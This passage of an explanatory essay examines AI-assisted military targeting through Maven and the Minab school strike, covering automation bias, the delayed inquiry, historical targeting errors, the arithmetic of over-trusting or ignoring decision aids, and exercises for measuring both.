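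It is not publicly established what part Claude played, if any. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one component of Maven, so a recommendation from Maven may not have come from a language model. The military may not have a full record either. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped find the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

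The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. This is probably true, and it matters for deciding who is responsible. But it does not rule out overreliance, because automation bias is by definition a fault in a person's decision.

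To settle that charge, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers saw, what else they could have opened and how much time they had. The Decoder relays a report that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If the reviewers could have opened that note but trusted the target list instead, they were like the students who ignored a correct gauge. If the note was in a system they could not reach, they were closer to the Patriot crew whose data link had not arrived.

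The inquiry that might answer this has moved slowly. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and the report was still unpublished on 23 October. An official attributed the earlier delay to failures that went back years. Even if that is true, the delay has also left other staffs without a public account of what their reviewers should look for.

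At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that their concern went beyond weapons that choose targets by themselves. The Minab case supports their argument only in part. A reviewer who spent an extra hour rereading the same database would have approved the same coordinates, but the time would have helped if the reviewer had also checked recent images or the school's website.

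The military's own changes fit this diagnosis. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts decide whether a building is civilian. Staffs have also added more public information to the process. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an outdated entry stays there for the next staff until a person changes it.

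Even a perfect check on each building would not prevent another kind of over-trust. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026) in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can help a force strike more targets, but it does not show whether striking them will win the war. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

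### When officers ignore good advice

People made similar mistakes before they had fluent advisers. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they checked did not show that the embassy had moved there. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew and analysts had far more than 86 seconds. They had followed one victim's car for about eight hours, which gave them more behaviour to misinterpret, and they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

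An adviser that questioned such a conclusion could save lives, but only if someone listened. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data on their consoles but believed one another instead. By the rough adjustment above, the cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed.

In the Air Force's DASH-3 contest, the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time and the crews' plans 48 per cent. At those rates, if a distrustful staff threw away half of the tool's plans at random and wrote its own instead, only about 73 per cent would be viable. Officers who rejected mainly the bad plans would do better than the tool, but they would have to recognise which plans were bad, and the crews' own plans give little reason to think they could. The figures come from one favourable test of one tool, so they do not justify approving whatever an adviser produces.

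Staffs are more likely to learn to ignore warnings than any other kind of advice. Suppose a checking program reviews the invented list of 1,000 targets, which contains 20 errors, and flags 16 of the errors along with a tenth of the 980 sound targets. Only about one in seven of its 114 flags is correct. If analysts come to dismiss half of the flags unread, they will catch about eight errors instead of 16. The flags added to Maven since Minab could run into the same problem if they are often wrong, but the public accounts do not give their accuracy.

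A staff can use exercises to test whether its officers over-trust the program or ignore it. It can add targets with known faults to a list, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and sound targets that the program has wrongly flagged. The number of faulty targets that reviewers approve measures over-trust in the list, and the number of correct flags they dismiss measures neglect of good advice. Reviewers would have to work at the pace they expect in war, because the share of faults they catch with an hour per target would be a poor guide to what they would catch in 86 seconds.
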